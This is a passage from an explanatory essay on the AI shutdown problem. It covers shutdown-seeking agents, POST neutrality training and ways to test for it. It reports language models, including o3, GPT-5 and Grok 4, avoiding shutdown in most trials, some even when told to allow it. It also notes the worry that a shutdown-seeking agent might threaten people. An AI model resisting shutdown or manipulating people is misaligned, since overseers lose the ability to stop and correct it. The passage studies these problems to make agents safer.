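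*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, instead drops the third requirement and proposes agents whose final goal is to be shut down. An agent that escaped human control would switch itself off instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, for example by threatening them, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is less serious than it looks.

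### Whether training makes the problem easier

Thornley's case depends on POST being easier to train into an agent than good goals or an aversion to resisting shutdown. There is reason to expect this, since the length of a run is easy to record and the rule doesn't depend on complicated human preferences. But Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that robust POST might be as hard to train as robust alignment, in which case it would not be a useful safeguard. They plan to compare how well POST and alternative conditions carry over to new situations.

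The most informative comparison would be to give several copies of a capable agent the same deliberately bad goal, then train some to satisfy POST and others simply not to resist shutdown. If the first group allowed shutdown more reliably in unfamiliar situations, with no more training than the second, POST would have reduced the difficulty. The results would be stronger if the probability of an agent giving something up to delay shutdown fell close to zero and stayed there after further training for other tasks.

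The difficulty would have moved into training if the agent were neutral only on tasks resembling the training questions, or if developers had to add examples for each new form of resistance. It would also have moved there if they had to keep correcting reckless choices one at a time, because they would then be teaching the agent human preferences after all. Control questions like those Llama failed can help show whether a model has become neutral or has only learned to avoid anything related to shutdown.

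Tests also need to distinguish resistance from confusion. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Three models from 2025, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that explaining exactly how to comply eliminated resistance in the three models they tested. A change in wording can therefore have a larger effect than the neutrality training had on Qwen and Llama, so a fair test must give trained and untrained agents equally clear instructions. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test, which could supply more varied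 situations than multiple-choice questions.
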